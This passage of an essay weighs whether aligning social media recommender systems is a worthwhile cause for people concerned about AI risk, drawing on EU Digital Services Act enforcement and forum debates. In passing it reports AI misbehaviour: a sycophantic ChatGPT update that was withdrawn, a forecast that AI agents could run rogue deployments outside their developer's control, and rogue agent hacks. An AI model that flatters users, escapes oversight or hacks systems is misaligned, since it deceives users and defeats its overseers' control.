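Giving users the option of an unprofiled feed has changed little. According to Szymielewicz, platforms mostly offer a chronological feed or a list of whatever is popular, and many people who try one switch back. Companies can then say that users prefer ranking by engagement, even though users have only rejected a poor alternative. The chronological feeds in the 2020 election experiments didn't reduce polarization, so even an unprofiled feed that people liked might not help with the harm that Segerie puts first.

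Articles 34 and 35 could do much more, since they cover the design of the main feed. Their weakness is that the companies assess themselves. Szymielewicz reports that the first round of assessments reused old material and focused on removing bad posts, with little about how the ranking might cause harm.

Cooper and Chapman work at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre in Washington, which has proposed a practical way to improve the risk assessments. Platforms already test thousands of design changes a year, and many keep a "holdout group" of users who don't get the changes. The institute wants platforms to include long-running holdouts in the assessments and share the overall results. If users with the new features were less satisfied after a year than users without them, the company would have to explain why. This would help detect effects that build up slowly, though not harms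 that reach everyone at once.

### Accusations, but few penalties

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties against the largest platforms. Since the middle of 2025 it has taken up several cases about recommender systems and addictive design:

| Date | Company | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June 2025 | AliExpress | Accepted binding commitments, including on the transparency of recommendations |
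| 26 January 2026 | X | Opened an investigation of its recommender systems and its chatbot, Grok |
| 6 February 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding on addictive design |
| 17 February 2026 | Shein | Opened an investigation that covers addictive design and recommendations |
| 10 July 2026 | Meta | Preliminary finding on the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook |
| 6 November 2026 | TikTok | Preliminary finding on "rabbit holes" in the For You feed |

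A preliminary finding is a formal accusation that the company can contest. If the Commission confirms it, the fine can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

As of 6 November 2026, the European Commission's enforcement list contained three fines under the DSA: €120 million for X in December 2025, €200 million for the online marketplace Temu in May 2026, and €550 million for AliExpress in July 2026. *The Commission takes the lead*, an overview by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains the first two. The Commission fined X for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor archive of its advertisements, and giving researchers too little access to data. It fined Temu for failing to properly assess the risk of illegal products. AliExpress is also a marketplace, so the Commission had not yet fined any social network over how it ranks its feed.

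The findings about TikTok and Meta are still a big step, because they target ranking by engagement itself. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented", according to its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). In the November case, it wants TikTok to give more weight to users' explicitly stated preferences and stop relying on viewing time, Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. X, meanwhile, is trying to get better at predicting viewing time. Officials told reporters that the TikTok case was, to their knowledge, the first of its kind anywhere and that it addressed "a business model", Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*.

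It may not succeed. TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate", and Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the similar case against Meta contestable. But the Commission has moved quickly on a narrower target. In 2024 it objected to a scheme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the scheme within days and agreed that August to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

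These cases also have little to do with the harms on Segerie's list. The Commission's main concern is mental health and compulsive use, especially among children. The closest match is an investigation of TikTok, which is partly about whether people manipulated the platform's recommendations. The Commission opened it in December 2024, after Romania's presidential election was annulled, and nearly two years later has not reached a decision. The Commission has not opened formal proceedings against YouTube, the platform Segerie thought most neglected, but has sent it five requests for information, the latest in October 2025.

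### What the commenters proposed

One LessWrong commenter was surprised that the essay had drawn so little interest, and asked to hear from anyone who thought the subject "a complete distraction". Nobody with that view replied. This is a pity, because commenters suggested several things to do but hardly questioned whether the problem is worth the effort.

alenoach came closest. They thought good recommendations mattered more for society's beliefs than prediction markets (a favourite subject on LessWrong), but did not know how much pressure on Facebook or TikTok could achieve. Someone replied that people used to say the same about AGI safety, where governance work had turned out to be much more tractable than expected. The analogy is loose. Still, European regulators are now challenging engagement ranking directly, which is more than most people would have predicted in 2024. Whether the feeds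 will change is another matter.

The most practical suggestion also came from alenoach, who noted that the team enforcing the DSA was short-staffed and that outsiders might help it detect violations automatically. A volunteer could write software that opens test accounts, watches a few sad videos on each, and records how quickly the feed fills with more. Amnesty's studies documented such rabbit holes on TikTok, and Dittmer, who wrote about the studies for Tech Policy Press, says the Commission's findings closely resemble Amnesty's. This suggests that outsiders can produce the kind of evidence a regulator needs, though it doesn't prove the studies influenced the case. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply for platforms' internal data under the DSA.

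Another commenter wanted warning labels on the most addictive platforms, like those on cigarettes. Several American states, including Minnesota, California and New York, have since passed laws requiring them. Labels may not do much on their own. In its case against Meta, the Commission objected that users could easily dismiss the company's time-management tools, and they could dismiss a warning label just as easily.

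One commenter proposed a Nutri-Score for recommender systems, after the European food label that grades products from A to E. This would be harder to design than a warning because every TikTok user gets a different feed, while every packet of the same biscuits has the same ingredients. Someone would also have to choose what to grade, and that choice matters a lot. In the experiments, the ranking that added news reduced polarization but gave people a worse experience. A grade might still work for something narrow, such as how effective the "not interested" button is.

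Several people preferred to give users control. One hoped for recommendation algorithms that people could edit and move between platforms. Another pointed out that Bluesky, a social network similar to X, already let people choose feeds built by other users, though most of these were simple keyword searches. Since then, Instagram has introduced a tool that lets people see and change the topics it has inferred they like, but Meta still does the ranking, and users can't take their choices to another platform. Panoptykon fought for an amendment to the DSA that would have forced large platforms to allow recommender systems from other providers, but the final law didn't include it.

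alenoach also asked what stops companies from making more ethical recommendations, and whether the difficulty lies in judging what is ethical or in the incentives. The reply was incentives, because more engagement means more profit. Griffith agrees, and imagines a platform dropping an aligned recommender after finding that happier users spend 30% less time on it. The losses in the experiment with five rankings were a matter of seconds a day. A company might accept a loss of that size to avoid a fine of 6% of its turnover, so the incentives may be easier to change than Griffith fears.

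No one in the thread answered a commenter who asked what the rationalist and effective altruist communities could do that bigger campaigns had not. The commenter named Tristan Harris and Jaron Lanier, two prominent critics of social media from inside the technology industry. Such campaigns already get plenty of public attention. Automated testing is a more promising niche, since people who evaluate AI models for dangerous behaviour already know how to probe a system that its developer controls, and the Commission will need such tests to check whether TikTok's feed has really changed.

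## Should people worried about advanced AI work on it?

Most people whose main worry is advanced AI can probably do more good by working on AI directly than by improving feeds. Segerie argues that better feeds would help AI safety politically, by leading to a better-informed public and better leaders, who would then make better decisions about AI. There is also a technical argument that researchers could learn how to align powerful AI by practising on recommender systems. That argument was reasonable in 2019, but chatbots have since weakened it. Segerie's own later views favour more direct work, which counts against his political argument.

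### Recommender systems as practice

Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that aligning a recommender system and aligning AGI share several technical problems, such as learning what people value from limited feedback. A company can ask a few thousand users whether they were glad to have watched a video, but it can't ask everyone about everything, so the software has to generalize from the answers it gets. Another shared problem is resisting manipulation. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly try to game Facebook and Google, with far more resources than any in-house team of testers. Because these systems have billions of users, researchers would quickly find out whether an idea worked.

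At the time, AI safety researchers were testing many of their ideas in simple simulated worlds, so a real system with real users was useful to them. Chatbots now offer most of the same advantages. Companies train them on human judgments, users tell them in plain language what they want, and attackers keep trying to get round their safeguards. Chatbots can also fail in the same way as feeds. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people too much, a fault that arose partly because the update gave weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Someone who wants to study the gap between what people like now and what they would endorse later can do so with a chatbot, which is much closer than a feed to the AI that safety researchers worry about.

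Vendrov and Nixon also saw ways the work could backfire. If feeds served people well, the public might trust AI in general and hand power to more advanced systems on which the same techniques no longer work. A company that learns how to reduce anger in a feed could also use that knowledge to increase it.

### What the estimates imply

Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time every year. If better recommendations made that time 1% better, the yearly gain would be 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to a year of life in full health. They thought fewer than 100 people were seriously working on the problem full-time, and that another 100 could solve much of it within a few years and might solve 1 to 10% of the AGI alignment problem along the way.

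Vendrov wrote that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". The pair thought the direct harm could be a hundred times larger or smaller, and could imagine the share of alignment solved being 0.1% or 90%.

Taken at face value, Vendrov and Nixon's figures favour working on AI safety directly. They borrowed an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, that an extra $10 million a year would have doubled spending on AI safety and cut AI risk by about 1%. They valued removing all AI risk at 3 billion QALYs a year, so a 1% cut would be worth 30 million. The same $10 million would pay for 100 recommender researchers at $100,000 each, who would gain up to 1 million QALYs directly. Vendrov and Nixon also expected solving the recommender problem to cut AI risk by 0.01 to 0.1%, which adds between 0.3 and 3 million. The total is at most 4 million QALYs, compared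 with 30 million for direct work on AI safety.

But these numbers can't settle the question, because the result depends on an odd step. To get from "1 to 10% of alignment solved" to a risk reduction of 0.01 to 0.1%, they multiplied by the 1% that doubling the AI safety budget would achieve. If solving a tenth of the alignment problem cut the risk by even roughly a tenth, work on recommender systems would be much more effective than the alternative. AI safety spending has also grown a great deal since then, so another $10 million would achieve less.

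Lê Nguyên Hoang, who later helped Segerie with his essay, wrote on the EA Forum in 2020 that the greatest priority was to align existing algorithms, above all YouTube's. He argued that a better algorithm could recommend videos about long-term risks, and that building it would be good practice for AGI. He also expected this work to help with recruitment, because engineers and politicians are easier to interest in a system they already use than in a hypothetical one.

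Two readers replied that he hadn't compared this work with anything else. Hoang answered that the effects are hard to quantify, and that the low confidence of earlier estimates shows how neglected the subject is. Even if he is right, a benefit that nobody can estimate is a poor reason to rank a cause first.

### Rohin Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted there was a major problem to solve, though he wasn't convinced that feeds were harmless either. Commenting on Vendrov and Nixon's post, he went through the four links they gave as evidence of harm. Two were news articles, which he ignores on principle. One was a study of what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and the last was about phones, which might distract people through email as easily as through feeds.

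Shah argued that without a clear problem to fix, it's hard to know whether a change will help or hurt. If a company trains its feed on what users say they would want on reflection, and the people who answer its surveys are unusually earnest, the feed may take away the mindless fun that everyone else enjoys. A feed that favours bridging content might stop recommending news, because politics nearly always divides people, and this would leave voters more ignorant. He also asked why altruists should expect to do better than the companies' own staff.

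His other objection was that people who want to solve AGI alignment should work on whatever helps it most, which he didn't expect to be recommender systems. Much of the work on recommender systems and AGI alignment needs the same skills, so being good at one is rarely a reason to avoid the other.

Vendrov agreed that the evidence of specific harms was weak, and added a note to the post in October 2021 saying so. But he didn't think his case depended on that evidence. He thought that using people's considered judgments to train feeds, or letting people describe what they want in plain language, would probably be good even if feeds were doing no particular damage, and that we would also learn which ways of interacting with AI lead to good outcomes. Shah was not persuaded, and wrote that people might use a plain-language feed to search for proof that their opponents are terrible and become much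 more polarized than before.

A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommendations raised a more basic difficulty: they didn't know how to measure alignment. Subscribers say they want uplifting documentaries, then watch reality crime shows. If Netflix recommended the documentaries and more people cancelled, would that mean they truly preferred not to have Netflix? This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use recommender systems as a test bed, since a test needs a way to tell success from failure.

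The objection about evidence is a bigger problem for Segerie than for Vendrov. Vendrov could drop the claims about harm and still argue for the technical benefits, but Segerie's political route depends on feeds making the public worse informed or more hostile. The later experiments partly answer Shah by showing that hostile posts make people slightly colder towards the other side, but they don't show that feeds affect what people understand about AI.

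The worry about doing harm applies to Segerie too. Removing viral reshares from Facebook left people knowing less about the news, and even a feed that taught people more about AI risk could backfire. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie (2026) discusses Richard Ngo's argument that raising awareness without concrete proposals can lead people to join the AI race or found new AI companies. Segerie partly agrees, but thinks advocates now have clear proposals. Advocates can present these in meetings, but a feed that only shows more content about AI risk may alert people to the danger without telling them about the proposals.

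Shah argues that people who want politicians to make better decisions about AI can work on that directly, by talking to them about it. This is the hardest of Shah's points for Segerie to answer.

### The other 80%

Segerie replied to people who care most about human survival that, even if there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, it is worth improving the future we would have in the other 80% of cases. That's true, but the same argument supports working on better schools or cheaper housing. To decide what to work on, we have to compare that improvement with how much the same effort could reduce the risk of catastrophe.

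Here is a comparison with invented numbers. Say that a future without a catastrophe is worth 100 points and a future with one is worth nothing. Making the good futures 1% better adds one point in 80% of cases, or 0.8 on average. Cutting the risk by one percentage point adds a full point. So better feeds would be worth as much as cutting the risk from 20% to 19.2%, provided that the improvement lasts forever. If it lasts ten years, its value depends on how much of the future we count:

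| What better feeds achieve | Average gain in points | Equally valuable cut in AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Life is 1% better forever | 0.8 | 20% to 19.2% |
| Life is 1% better for 10 of the next 50 years | 0.16 | 20% to 19.84% |
| Life is 1% better for 10 of the next 1,000 years | 0.008 | 20% to 19.992% |

Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a fairly strong reason to work on feeds, if they can make life 1% better. For someone who counts the next thousand years, a tiny reduction in risk is worth more. The 80% hardly matters, because even with no chance of catastrophe, the gain in the first row would only rise from 0.8 to 1. So Segerie's reply shows that better feeds have some value, but not that they should be anyone's priority.

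Ten years may also be optimistic. In many of the futures in the 80%, advanced AI goes well and could build far better recommender systems than ours or replace feeds altogether. Improvements made now would then help only until it arrived. Even without superintelligence, Vendrov and Nixon expected companies to adopt aligned recommender systems once somebody had shown they were practical and profitable. Their median guess was that 10 to 30 researchers, working for three to five years, could bring that moment forward by three years, which would be a real but temporary benefit.

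A temporary improvement could still have permanent effects if it came at the right time. If healthy democracies are more likely to keep advanced AI out of a dictator's hands, their health when that AI arrives matters a lot. But this argument is a version of Segerie's political route, and it depends on every step of that route.

### More than ten years

In 2024, Segerie suggested this work to people whose AI timelines were over ten years. By the middle of 2026, he no longer seemed to be one of them, writing that "we're plausibly only a few years from a catastrophe". In a later comment, he paraphrased the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra as saying that "we might have less than 6 months (in spirit)". Cotra's claim was narrower. She expected frontier AI agents to "likely be capable of establishing such a rogue deployment in six months", meaning that they could operate outside their developer's control.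 An AI could do that without being superintelligent or causing a catastrophe. Still, people who share Segerie's current views don't meet his ten-year condition.

The condition is about how long it takes to change society, and some changes are much quicker than others. A company can change its feed in days, as Facebook did after the 2020 election, but getting a company to want to is slow, as the DSA's record so far shows. So a few narrow projects might be useful even on short timelines. For example, platforms could agree in advance on temporary ranking changes that help reliable information spread faster than rumours in an AI emergency, which would be much easier than redesigning YouTube.

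People who expect advanced AI to take more than ten years can still follow Segerie's original advice. But the extra time would also help AI safety research and lobbying, so it doesn't by itself make working on feeds the better choice.

### Political will

Segerie's timelines have changed much more than his view that too few people understand AI risk. In 2026, he argued that the main obstacle to AI safety is a lack of political will. He said good safety practices exist, but companies don't apply them and governments don't enforce them, largely because the people in charge don't believe in the danger. He estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He admits to having "skin in this game", since he runs a think tank that tries to start such conversations.

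Segerie cites the fact that only one of 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI contained the word "takeover". A reader objected that this search was too narrow, and used an AI model to find 108 submissions (7%) that raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or humanity losing power. By either count, most participating organizations didn't raise the issue.

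If ignorance holds back AI policy, it matters whether feeds bury the subject, so the argument supports Segerie's old concern about mute news. He makes a similar complaint in a footnote, where he finds it "revealing about the information ecosystem" that reports of AI breaking into government systems were not the top story in the world. But the footnote belongs to a list of factors that he says his field can't control. His long list of things to do doesn't include fixing recommendation algorithms, and he mentions the DSA only as an example of a law with hardly any strong enforcement. There is little sign that he has returned to the subject of his 2024 essay. The closest is CeSIA's work with the EU's AI Office on tests for harmful manipulation, which are for AI models, not feeds.

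Segerie instead wants more people to meet with policymakers. He cites an estimate that AI governance in the United States has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and thinks there should be at least as many advocates as researchers. He wants to reach few enough people for this to be realistic. If each of 1,000 policymakers needed ten one-hour meetings, the meetings would take 10,000 hours, or about a year's work for six people, though getting the appointments would take much longer. Changing what YouTube shows to billions of people is a much less direct way to reach those policymakers.

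Feeds are better suited to moving large numbers of people slightly. Segerie notes that even deep canvassing, in which a volunteer talks with a voter on the doorstep for ten minutes, shifts attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The five alternative rankings changed affective polarization by 0.027. These are different outcomes, so the comparison is loose. But even if a ranking has a smaller effect, a company could apply it to hundreds of millions of people at almost no extra cost per person. This would help put public pressure on politicians, which Segerie also thinks is important, though he considers persuading policymakers more neglected.

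By August 2026, Segerie was asking for much more than conversations. Early that month, Willison (2026) reported on a letter in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and other prominent AI figures asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. After OpenAI paused some of its training later in the month, Segerie accused Anthropic of "defecting" because it hadn't announced a pause. He argued that even a symbolic one-week pause would make international news and build political will. Anthropic may already have been pausing when he wrote this. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company revealed at the start of September that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks.

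With news like this, people hear much more about AI risk than they did in 2024. Segerie now thinks the public has the right feeling for the wrong reasons: "People already hate AI. We just need to point to the good reasons." A better feed might help with that, but campaigners don't have to wait for one. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, which campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One paid collaboration with a YouTuber got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that the group sponsored got 1.8 million. We don't know how many viewers changed their minds, but the collaboration alone got about 200 times as many views as ControlAI's own videos, without any change to YouTube's algorithm.
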